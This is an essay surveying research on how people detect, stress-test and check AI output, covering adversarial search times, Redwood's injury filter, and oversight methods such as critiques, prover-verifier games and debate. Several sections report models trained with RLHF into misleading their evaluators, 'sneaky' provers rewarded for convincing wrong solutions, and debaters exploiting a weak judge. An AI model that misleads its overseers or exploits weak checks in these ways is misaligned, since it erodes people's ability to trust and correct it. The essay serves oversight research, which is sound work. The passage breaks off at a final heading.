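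The description "only experts can tell" would probably fit all five sources in the panel's table, but it is too coarse to show how much they differ in deceiving individual experts. The panel's vote was right about at least 98% of the articles in every set, and people without the panel's experience did little better than chance on GPT-4o, the only source they saw. Yet individual experts mistook humanised articles from o1-pro for human writing far more often than they did GPT-4o's articles.

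Individual scores are more precise, but the readers differed in which source they found hardest. Reader 2 made 15 mistakes on the set with Claude's articles and one on the set with GPT-4o's. Reader 3 made none with Claude's and 25 with o1-pro's. Reader 4 made none with o1-pro's and five with GPT-4o's. The last gap could be due to chance or practice, but the first two are too large for that. A developer who consulted only Reader 3 would have concluded that o1-pro's writing was almost indistinguishable from a person's, while one who consulted only Reader 4 would have concluded that it was easy to tell apart.

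Professionals could find differences between human and machine translations in both 2021 and 2024, but they preferred the human translations in 2021 and the best machine translations in 2024.

A finding that only experts can tell the difference is more informative when the difference is a flaw than when it is whether a person or a machine produced the work. The machine translations into German that Freitag and colleagues studied had about four times as many error points for mistranslation as the human ones, and crowd workers hardly marked them down for it. Anyone who relies on such a translation without reading both languages well is likely to accept serious errors. The finding is a useful warning for those readers, though it doesn't establish which of two systems makes fewer errors. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, deliberately uses a similar gap by including questions that specialists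 can answer and skilled non-experts usually can't.

Human judges can still rank models if the same people judge every model on the same material, with old and new outputs mixed together. The judges' knowledge and strictness then apply to all the models. Each new comparison would have to include the older models again, because last year's scores reflect what judges knew then.

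## How long people take to find a failure

Someone who tests a system for faults has to think of an input on which it fails, without knowing whether one exists, whereas the judges in the detection and translation experiments were given something to assess. A system with fewer faults should take longer to break, so search time seems like a natural measure of robustness.

### Paid attempts to fool a model

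*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) recorded how much effort people spent looking for a model's failures over three rounds. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a sentence follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. An online worker received a short passage and one of these labels, and had to write a sentence that fitted the label but that the model would misclassify. One passage said that a Mexican journalist had been assassinated. The worker wrote that another individual had "laid waste to" him, which follows from the passage, but the model answered "neither". Other workers checked each apparent failure, and the researchers trained a stronger model before the next round.

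| Round and passages | Attempts that gave a confirmed failure | Reported attempts (mean) | Reported time (mean) | All attempts per confirmed failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Wikipedia | 18.3% | 3.4 | 199 s | 5.5 |
| 2, Wikipedia | 8.1% | 6.4 | 355 s | 12.4 |
| 3, all sources | 8.6% | 6.4 | 284 s | 11.6 |
| 3, Wikipedia only | 6.9% | 7.4 | 337 s | 14.5 |

Nie and colleagues write that attempts and time both went up in later rounds, but the average time rose only between the first and second rounds. It fell in the third, even on Wikipedia passages alone, though the median for those passages stayed at about 189 seconds. Workers made more attempts on those passages but spent less time on each attempt, about 46 seconds instead of 56. They may have had more practice, and the researchers had also raised the pay. The share of successful attempts on Wikipedia passages fell in every round, so it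 tracked the models' improvement better than time did.

The reported attempts also understate the work, because workers had to stop after five tries in the first round and ten in the later ones. The last column of the table accounts for unsuccessful searches by dividing all attempts by the number of confirmed failures. This nearly doubles the figures for the later rounds.

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, found a similar pattern with reading-comprehension questions. Workers wrote questions to beat three increasingly strong models, and the share that succeeded fell from 59% to 47% and then 44%. The mean time for a task of up to five questions rose from 552 seconds to 722, then fell to 686. The successful questions also became harder for people. At least one of three other workers could reproduce the writer's answer to 88% of the questions that beat the weakest model,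 but only 83% of those that beat the strongest. Some of the failures found in a strong model are therefore less clear, because other people don't reach the writer's answer either.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a public website for this kind of search and proposed measuring a model's quality by the share of attempts that make it fail. Across the first four tasks, between 33% and 44% of attempts produced a confirmed failure. Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing tasks because the models and interfaces differed. For *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) used the site to collect questions about photographs that a leading model answered wrongly. Finding each question took an average of 5.25 tries and 226 seconds.

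The tools and instructions that searchers receive can affect the time as much as the model does, so a developer could truthfully report very different times for the same model. *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) measured the time per confirmed failure for a question-answering model that earlier attacks had helped to strengthen. Workers with a bonus for beating the model needed about 81 minutes. Those who wrote questions with no model to beat needed 3.2 hours. When a program suggested questions that the model was likely to get wrong, workers needed 29 minutes.

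### Redwood Research's injury filter

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to make failures extremely rare. They used a simple task as a stand-in for situations where a single failure would be catastrophic. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote the next one. A second model, the filter, had to reject any continuation that introduced a physical injury. An injury that got past the filter counted as a failure.

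The team trained the filter on ordinary story extracts and then attacked it in three ways. Contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the filter scored as safe, GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and contractors used a tool to rewrite other passages. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the filter's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. After each kind of attack, the team added the new examples to the training data.

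| Average time to find a failure | Original filter | Filter trained on all the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 min (95% interval 16–24) | 44 min (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 min (12–14) | 26 min (24–29) |

Training on attacks roughly doubled the search time but made no visible difference to how well the filter worked on ordinary text. The team tested the original and retrained filters on 100,033 new passages, 2,447 of which contained an injury, and each filter missed two of the injuries. The original filter was already this reliable because the team had set it to reject anything slightly suspicious, including about a quarter of harmless passages. In an earlier version of the paper, Ziegler and colleagues estimated that about 0.003% of the continuations the original filter let through in normal use would contain an injury. Someone reading those continuations at random would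 have to check about 33,000 to find an injury, while a contractor trying to cause a failure needed 20 minutes.

The attacks that beat the final filter worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of its remaining faults were old ones that the training had missed. This fits the less reassuring interpretation of longer search times, that training removes faults mainly where testers have looked. The failures that contractors found later were milder and often only implied an injury. In one, a character who has just died sees her smiling father, which suggests that he is dead too. But members of the research team, who searched differently, could still find explicit injuries. After publication, one of them took about 40 minutes to write a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the filter gave it a 0.1% chance of containing an injury.

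The team later said that the tone of its first announcement had been too positive for such weak results, since training on attacks had neither reduced random failures nor eliminated the worst ones. The search times support this more modest account. One person working without the tool finds 24 failures in an eight-hour day at 20 minutes each, and still finds about 11 at 44 minutes each. The search time would have to double more than three more times before finding one failure took a day's work, and about eleven more times before it took a year's. A twofold improvement therefore matters little to someone who needs only one failure.

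### Searches that find nothing

When some people give up, averaging only the successful searches underestimates how long it takes to find a failure. Suppose ten testers each search for up to ten hours. Four of them find a failure, after two, three, five and six hours, and the other six search for the full ten hours and find nothing. The successful searches last four hours on average, but the group works for 76 hours in total and finds four failures, so a better estimate is 19 hours per failure. Ziegler and colleagues calculated their main figures this way, dividing the total time contractors spent by the number of successes.

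This estimate assumes that testers find failures at a constant average rate, and it can be very imprecise when there are few failures. In their earlier version, Ziegler and colleagues reported an informal test in which one contractor found a failure every 20 minutes with the rewriting tool but only one in three and a half hours without it, a difference they described as tenfold. One failure in three and a half hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average from 38 minutes to 138 hours per failure. The later experiment put the tool's benefit at 1.5 to 1.7 times.

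If nobody finds anything, dividing by the number of failures is impossible, but the search still sets an upper limit on the rate. At a constant rate of r failures per hour, the chance of finding nothing in T hours is e^(−rT). Ten people who search for ten hours each provide 100 hours. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a search would come up empty only 5% of the time:

e^(−100r) = 0.05, so r = ln(20)/100 ≈ 3/100 per hour

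After a hundred hours without a failure, the testers can therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only an average search time shorter than about 33 hours. If the true average were 33 hours, a second team would have a 95% chance of finding a failure in another hundred hours, and 10,000 users who each spent an hour trying would find about 300. Showing that a failure takes at least 1,000 hours to find on average would require about 3,000 hours of searching without finding one. The same arithmetic applies to the hours of expert safety testing that developers publish.

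Some evidence supports a constant rate when many people search separately for common failures. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021), 104 online workers attacked an unchanged model over 20 rounds. Their success rate stayed roughly level, and varied mainly because some workers were better at fooling the model than others. A separate group's success rate fell when the researchers retrained the model after every round.

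Individuals can improve quickly, however. *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022) reports on sessions in which one person tried to fool a question-answering model. The share of successful attempts rose from zero in the first session to 44%, 50% and 61% in the next three. Sessions with two people showed no such trend, possibly because the pairs changed. If people learn this quickly, 100 hours from one person are not equivalent to the first ten hours of ten different people, because the one person might do much better by the end than at the start.

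A new idea can change the rate much more abruptly. Someone attacking the injury filter may find no failures for hours, then think of implying a death by describing the afterlife, and afterwards write a new variation every few minutes. If all failures came about this way, 100 hours without one would limit only how often such testers have the idea, not how many failures follow from it. The limit also applies only to people like the testers. Ten people with the same training may all overlook the same approach, and then we learn little more from their combined 100 hours than from ten hours by one of them.

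Once someone shares a failure, the next person needs only the time it takes to copy it. The average time an individual needs then matters less than the time until anyone succeeds. If a failure takes 1,000 hours to find on average and 10,000 people search independently at the same constant rate, the first success comes after about six minutes on average. Failures can also carry over to other models. Sheng and colleagues collected questions against one model, and most of the other models they tested answered only 25% to 34% of them correctly, while people answered 91%.

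Testers can learn how much evidence a fruitless search provides by searching for a fault that they know was planted. In 2025, for example, Samuel Marks and colleagues had teams race to uncover an objective hidden in a model. A team that finds nothing in such an exercise has missed the fault, so repeated exercises could show how often teams with a given amount of time and access miss faults of that kind. The results would apply to real faults only if those were about as hard to find as the planted ones.

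### Simple failures in strong models

In these timed experiments, people attacked models from 2022 or earlier. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) looked for simple failures in much stronger models. The team, from Google, wrote questions that need no specialist knowledge, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries. They then wrote similar versions of each question and kept only those that at least one model also got wrong. After further checks, 136 questions remained, each in four versions.

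Four people tried each original question without tools, and the team kept only those that at least three of them solved. On these questions, people were right 91% of the time and typically took about a minute.

Kelly and colleagues then tested 18 models, 16 of which came out after the team had finished collecting questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the most accurate, at 97.8%. A user who asked it these questions in random order would find a mistake about once in 45 answers, or every 45 minutes if checking each answer took a minute. With the weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the user would find one about every three answers.

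Those times leave out much of the work of an ordinary search, because the team had already chosen questions that defeated earlier models. It doesn't report how long choosing them took. The results show that simple failures persist in the strongest models, but not how common they are in everyday use.

Kelly and colleagues put more weight on a stricter score, which requires a model to be right four times in a row on each of the four versions of a question. GPT-6.2 Astra did this for 92% of the questions, and the five best models averaged 86%. It's unclear whether people would do better, because each person answered only the original version of a question, and only once. If a person is right 91% of the time and mistakes are independent, the chance of 16 correct answers in a row is 21%, but human mistakes may well be less random than that.

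Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were repeatable. It got about 11 of the 544 versions wrong almost every time, so anyone who learned of one of these could reproduce the mistake at once. The failures were also narrow. On one question about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few mistakes. A tester who tried only one of those three would probably have concluded that the models could handle the question.

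People may also search in the wrong places, because they and the models find different things difficult. Human accuracy was lowest on mathematical and algorithmic questions (76%) and highest on questions about pictures (84%). The models showed the reverse order, with 98% on mathematical and algorithmic questions and 83% on pictures. The people answered a larger set of questions than the models, so only the order of the categories can be compared, not the percentages. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, and overlapping objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, repeatedly caused them. A tester who assumes that a model will struggle with whatever people find hard could spend ten hours on logic puzzles without finding a failure, even if a picture of bunched keys would have revealed one within a minute.

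## Experiments in which people check AI answers under a time limit

A person who checks an AI system's work has to decide whether to accept an answer it has already given, usually in limited time, whereas a tester looks for failures. Researchers study this using questions they know the answers to, so that they can count how often people accept a wrong answer.

### Two ways to make a question hard

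Many of these experiments use questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles that average about 5,000 tokens. Five people read each question and its four options, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and another five seconds to answer. The questions that most of the five got wrong make up the hard subset, which is half of the dataset.

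The hurried readers earned 20 cents per correct answer and averaged $1.03 per ten questions, so they were right about half the time. When three people read the whole text and voted, they were right 93.5% of the time, and 89.1% on the hard subset. Voting accounts for some of the gap between the two groups. The "hard" label is also noisy, because a question that each hurried reader has an even chance of answering correctly will end up in the hard subset half the time.

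GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, tests the effect of expertise rather than of a time limit. Specialists wrote multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with a 25% chance of being guessed correctly. Other specialists in the same field answered 65% of them correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

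Almost anyone who reads the whole story can answer a QuALITY question, so its difficulty can be measured in minutes. Time is a poor measure of difficulty for GPQA, because even after half an hour, non-experts scored only nine percentage points above guessing. A longer time limit would do little to make up for not having a degree in the subject.

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA in 2023, and by the end of 2025 the best models from OpenAI and Google scored above 90% on its most carefully vetted questions, so the dataset can no longer separate the strongest models. Specialists still do better on its questions than non-experts. A non-expert who asks a current model such questions will get mostly right answers and may be unable to tell which are wrong. Checking an answer that comes with an explanation could be easier than answering from scratch, but a wrong answer can also come with a persuasive explanation.

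### Answers that became more convincing but no more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make wrong answers more persuasive. RLHF usually relies on a reward model to predict people's approval.

The first task used QuALITY questions cut down to two options. The model chose one and argued for it, and 35 experienced readers, with the story in front of them, had three minutes to decide which was right. In the second task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could run it on their own tests. Wen and colleagues had noticed that people mostly wrote a few simple tests, so instead of using a reward model for the programs, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset.

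| Task and reward | False acceptance rate, before and after training | All wrong judgements, before and after | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Stories, reward model for general chat | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

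The models were hardly more accurate after training. In the first row, people ended up judging answers less accurately than a coin toss would. Greater leniency can't explain that when about half of the answers are right, because approving every answer would make only about 50% of the judgements wrong.

Wen and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Evaluators didn't know which version of the model they were judging and never saw the same question twice. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that both versions got wrong, so they don't reflect the trained model failing on different questions. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task, made more mistakes when judging the trained model, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead of apparent correctness, the models' wrong answers misled people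 much less.

Evaluators spent at least as much time checking the trained model's answers as they had before the training. They used the full three minutes on the stories with both versions, and their average time on the programs rose by 3%, from 540 to 558 seconds. The share of faulty programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points, which monitoring checking time alone would have missed.

### Whether more time would have helped

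For the stories, more time would probably have removed most of the effect. A typical story is nearly 4,000 words long and takes about 15 minutes to read, and people who read the whole text answer about 90% of even the hard questions correctly. The trained model often supported its wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, which is much easier to recognise after reading the story.

The evaluators were also close to their time limit when checking programs, but extra time might have helped little unless they used it for a different kind of check. Faulty programs from the trained model could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. One passed its evaluator's four tests and completely convinced them, although it passed only 27% of the dataset's own tests. It was also harder to read than the untrained model's attempt, which pushed people towards testing it instead of following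 its logic. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limits, so the effect of extra time is a guess.

### Problems with the training

A more serious objection is that the models and the reward models had so little information in training that arguing more persuasively was almost the only way for the models to earn more reward. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the experiment's code cut the stories to 482 tokens during training, less than a tenth of the average length. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the story.

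Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the second row of the table with full stories, a newer base model and a prompt to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward without becoming more accurate. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. So at least one of the other changes, such as the newer model or the step-by-step prompt, must have mattered as well as the missing text, but they didn't test these changes separately.

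In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online version of the critique, Wen and colleagues reply that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people with no time to check a long text. They add that companies with limited computing power also shorten inputs. The first point is a reasonable explanation for withholding the story from the reward model, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained should see only a tenth of it.

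Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the part of the experiment with people, so its measurement stands. Under a three-minute limit, people accepted this model's wrong answers far more often after its training. But the stories are no longer good evidence that ordinary training has this effect. The programming result has held up better. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, which may have encouraged cramped and unreadable programs, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

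Newer studies support the general worry, though they did not measure how long people spent checking answers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF increased the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%, and also increased misleading language. In answers on political topics, weasel words became about 10% more frequent and empty rhetoric about 6% more frequent.

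### Critiques written by a model

Researchers in scalable oversight look for methods that let people supervise AI work they could not judge well on their own. One of the simplest methods is to have a model point out possible flaws in the work.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to find as many flaws as they could in summaries of long texts. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that a person had deliberately hidden. Without help, people found the hidden flaw 27% of the time. With eight model-written critiques to choose from, they found it 45% of the time. The researchers set no time limit and told people to take as long as they needed to be thorough. Since people working without help missed most of the hidden flaws even with no deadline, Wen and colleagues' evaluators might still have missed some errors with a longer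 one.

The critiques raised the rate at which people detected flaws by two-thirds, but made them slightly slower because they had more flaws to write down. Judged by time alone, the critiques would look useless or mildly harmful.

At OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. The researchers used these examples to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes code reviews. Other contractors reviewed code without knowing where the bugs were. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did.

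McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' poor performance mainly to short reviews, although fifty minutes was evidently enough time to write more, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. Contractors wrote more comprehensive reviews with CriticGPT's comments than without them. The reviews written with CriticGPT's comments contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own, but more than reviews by people working alone.

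Whether critiques will keep up with better models is an open question. Saunders and colleagues found that people noticed fewer flaws in summaries written by larger models, but that the models' ability to criticise their own work improved faster. However, they found no sign that larger models were closing the gap between noticing a flaw and being able to explain it, and a flaw the model can't explain doesn't help the person checking.

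### Answers written to be checked

A model could also make checking easier by writing clearer answers. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied this with school mathematics problems. Contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether a worked solution was valid, without paper or a calculator. Over 70 people made almost 16,000 judgements.

When the researchers rewarded a model only for reaching the right answer, it became more accurate but its solutions became harder to check. People judged them less accurately and more slowly, and by late in training much of the text was unintelligible. To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues used a training game with several rounds:

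1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict which solutions are correct.
2. A much larger model, the prover, writes solutions in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
3. A new verifier trains on a mixture that includes the latest solutions, and the next round begins.

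Over the rounds, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and needed less time to label them correctly. By the end, the solutions were as easy to check as the model's original ones and were correct much more often. They were still less accurate than solutions from the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

The same training also made the sneaky solutions harder to catch. The evidence is a pilot in which ten people had a one-minute limit and saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result. The result is still plausible, because the sneaky role rewards solutions that are hard to catch. Making honest work easier to check doesn't guarantee that people will catch dishonest work more easily, and this difference would not have shown up in a study that reported only the time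 people spent on the helpful solutions.

The 45-second limit is somewhat artificial, because most adults could solve these problems themselves in a few minutes and compare answers. It simulates checking solutions to problems that the checker couldn't solve at all, where an unreadable solution would be a much greater obstacle. No published experiment appears to have repeated this study, or the two on critiques, with people checking answers from the much stronger models of 2025 and 2026.

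### Debate

Researchers have used newer models to study debate, in which two advisers argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than telling one. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

In Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the advisers were mostly members of a university debating team, and the questions came from QuALITY's hard subset. Only the advisers could read the story, but they could show the judge short quotations that the software verified. The judge decided when to stop and lost a few points for each extra round. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as advisers and set the length at three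 rounds and at most 900 words.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The experiment did not use a hidden text. Participants answered, read a debate of about 600 words between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again.

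| Experiment | Advisers | Before or without help | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | About 50% | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | About 50% | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 41% (debate), 51% (consultancy) | 58% | 49% |

In the best results from 2023 and 2024, judges who read a few hundred words came close to the accuracy of people who had read the whole story. The human debaters revealed only 3.5% of the text on average. This reduced the effort of checking, but it depended on a source that both sides could quote and a program that verified the quotations. Many disputes about whether an answer is right can't be settled with verified quotations. Carro and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which debate didn't consistently beat answering directly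 when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

Their own result is much weaker than the early ones. Debate significantly improved on people's first answers, but it mostly brought them from below chance to slightly above it. Judges' final accuracy was 58%, but the reported percentages imply only about 92 judges. The margin of error is therefore roughly ten points, and the judges may have done no better than guessing. The nine-point gap between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance. A weighted vote among several judges did better, at 65%. The questions are very different from QuALITY's, so the lower figures don't show that stronger debaters made judging harder.

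AI judges in the same study were far more accurate before reading a debate than people were after one. GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time before reading a debate and 90% afterwards, while Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. On questions like these, someone who wanted the right answer would do better to ask a model than to judge a debate between two models, but asking a model doesn't help if the purpose is to check whether models can be trusted.

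Evidence conflicts on what happens as the advisers improve. When Khan and colleagues made their advisers more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites 2025 experiments on four oversight games, in which success rates fell in all four as the supervised system became stronger. Debate did best when the gap in ability was the same. Carro and colleagues also mention a 2026 study in which debaters trained against a weaker AI judge learned to exploit its mistakes, much as Wen and colleagues' programs exploited simple tests. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, concludes that it is too early to rank debate against other oversight methods for AI agents in commercial use.

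### Better checking or deference

Assistance can shorten checking because it directs the reviewer to the right place, or because the reviewer stops checking and trusts the assistant. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer has 100 answers to check, 20 of them flawed, and an assistant flags 14 of the 20.

| How the reviewer works | Minutes per answer | Flawed answers accepted, out of 20 | Accepted among the 6 the assistant missed |
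|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Checks the flags, then looks for more | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Accepts the assistant's verdict | 1 | 6 | 6 |

The reviewer who defers has stopped checking, but only the last column shows this. Deferring is ten times faster than working alone, and looks like the best method if only time is measured. It also looks like an improvement on the overall false acceptance rate, which is 30% instead of 40%. To calculate the last column, an experimenter needs to know where the flaws are and which of them the assistant missed.

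Deferring to the assistant is sensible when it is reliable and the aim is only to get more answers right, but much less safe when it has the same blind spots as the model under review. Saunders and colleagues used one model both to write summaries and to criticise them, so its critiques could easily miss flaws it hadn't recognised while writing. Deferring would be even less safe if the assistant were deceptive.

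McAleese and colleagues ran their critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, reviewers who saw its comments agreed in 24% of cases that it was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second reviewer rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. Part of the gap arises because the 24% figure covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. The rest could be because the critic pointed out real errors that people had overlooked, or because reviewers deferred to its confident comments. Nobody had an independent list of the errors to show which explanation was right.

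Contractors who reviewed code with CriticGPT often deleted its comments, so they weren't accepting everything. But they seldom added comments of their own, and the joint reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's alone. They seem to have been filtering out false alarms more than looking for bugs CriticGPT had missed.

Saunders and colleagues checked whether people trusted the assistance too readily. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged whether each reported flaw was real. They accepted 71% of the flaws found with assistance and 73% of those found without it, so assistance did not make people much more credulous. Because people reported more flaws with assistance, though, the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

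Consultancy is a harder test of deference. The adviser is assigned the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always agrees scores 50%. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time, partly because it was bad at lying. A low false acceptance rate with an unskilled adviser is therefore weak evidence of how people would do with a skilled one.

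In the same experiment, debates between people took 2.7 rounds on average, compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and led to more correct verdicts. The judges needed less time because they learned more from each round. But they sometimes stopped too early. In a third of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their minds, before the other side could respond. In the other set-ups, judges carried on too long. They learned so little from extra rounds of consultancy, or of debate between copies of GPT-4, that on average they would have scored better by declaring the two answers equally likely at the start.

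Known errors can separate these cases, but they may not resemble the errors that matter. McAleese and colleagues found that inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to spot than the natural bugs in their second test set. The natural bugs were easier to spot partly because the set included only bugs that a reviewer had already caught. Neither set contains natural bugs that every reviewer missed, so neither can be used to measure directly how often people accept such bugs.

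## Time spent checking and repairing AI output at work

People check AI output at work every day. Nobody has a list of its errors, but software often records how long the checking takes. These records go back furthest in translation, where professionals were doing post-editing, their term for correcting machine drafts, long before chatbots existed.

### Three kinds of editing effort

The translation researcher Hans Krings divided the effort of post-editing into three parts. Temporal effort is the time it takes. Technical effort is the physical work of deleting, inserting and moving words. Cognitive effort is the thinking needed to notice a fault and decide how to fix it. The first two can be measured directly, with a clock and a keystroke log. *Time Is Effort* (2025) lists indirect ways to measure cognitive effort, such as recording pauses in typing, tracking eye movements and asking translators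 to think aloud.

The typing needed to correct an error can differ from the time and thought it takes. A missing "not" may take a minute to notice but only a few keystrokes to restore, while a misspelt name that appears twenty times takes many keystrokes and hardly any thought. *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021) tested how well automatic quality scores track each kind of effort. The scores correlated most strongly with technical effort (the editing itself), moderately with time, more weakly with the number of pauses and almost not at all with their length. This suggests that the three kinds of effort don't always rise and fall together, but pauses are only an indirect sign of thinking, so part of the weak correlation may be due to measurement error.

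*Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021) found a clearer difference between time and technical effort. Reviewers revised translations that other people had already post-edited, mixed with some raw machine output and some unedited human translations. They spent much longer on the unedited documents, yet they changed the raw machine output less than some of the post-edited texts.

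*Translator2Vec* (2019) cites a 2012 study that found that edit counts are a limited measure of cognitive effort and suggested measuring time instead. One company has done this on a very large scale.

### Seconds per word

Translated, a translation company in Rome, measures Time to Edit, which is the time a translator spends editing a passage divided by the number of words in it. Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* describes logs of more than 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelancers. According to The Next Web (2023), average Time to Edit fell from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to 2 seconds in January 2023, and at that rate would reach 1 second in around five years.

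Translated (2022) presented this as the first measurement of how fast AI is approaching "singularity", which the company defines as the point at which top translators can check a machine's translation as quickly as a colleague's translation that needs no changes. Reaching that point would be a real achievement in translation but would provide little evidence about AI's other abilities. Translated also sells machine translation, and its engine produced most of the later drafts.

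The forecast depends on editing time continuing to fall in a straight line. A fall of 1.5 seconds in about seven and a half years is 0.2 seconds a year, which gives 1 second after five more years but zero after ten. Checking a translation always takes some time, so the decline must eventually slow. If editing time falls by a constant percentage instead, it reaches 1 second after about nine years. The two trends differ by only a tenth of a second midway through the recorded period.

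The times come from logs, which is a strength, but the company filtered them. It removed sentences that translators left unchanged and sentences that took more than ten seconds per word. As an engine improves, translators leave more of its sentences unchanged, but the average includes only sentences they changed. The ten-second limit probably removed more sentences in the early years, when the drafts were worse. Both filters probably make the series understate the engines' progress.

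Other changes could have lowered the times without any improvement in the drafts. The editing program, Matecat, changed over the period, but Translated considers the effect negligible, partly because the time spent on perfect translations stayed stable. Those stable times help rule out a change in reading speed, but not faster ways of typing corrections, since perfect translations need none. Translators may also have become more practised, or the software that assigns jobs may have become better at picking fast translators. Translated expected sudden drops whenever a new engine arrived, but found a smooth decline. The company suggests that translators switched engines at different times, but a gradual improvement in the workforce would produce the same pattern.

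Translated also pays by the word, including machine-translated words, so translators earn more per hour if they edit less. This would distort the trend only if the pressure to hurry had grown, for example through lower rates or tighter deadlines.

The best evidence against falling standards is Translated's error counts. Raw machine translations contained about 50 errors per thousand words, which fell to 10 after one translator's review and 5 after a second. If reviewers add no errors, the first misses a fifth of the errors and the second misses half of those left. The company says the quality of its delivered translations has not changed significantly over the years, but it gives no yearly counts. If quality has held steady, careless editing doesn't explain the decline.

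A cleaner test would give comparable translators the same sentences in the same editing program every year. *DivEMT* (2022) used part of this design. It gave professional translators working into different languages the same source sentences and recorded their edits and seconds per word. Translated's own recent evidence relies more on quality measures. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities* tracks progress towards "language singularity" in errors per thousand words. In July 2026, the company presented quality scores and blind comparisons by professionals as evidence for its newest model, Lara 3 (Translated, 2026).

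### Minutes to repair an agent's code

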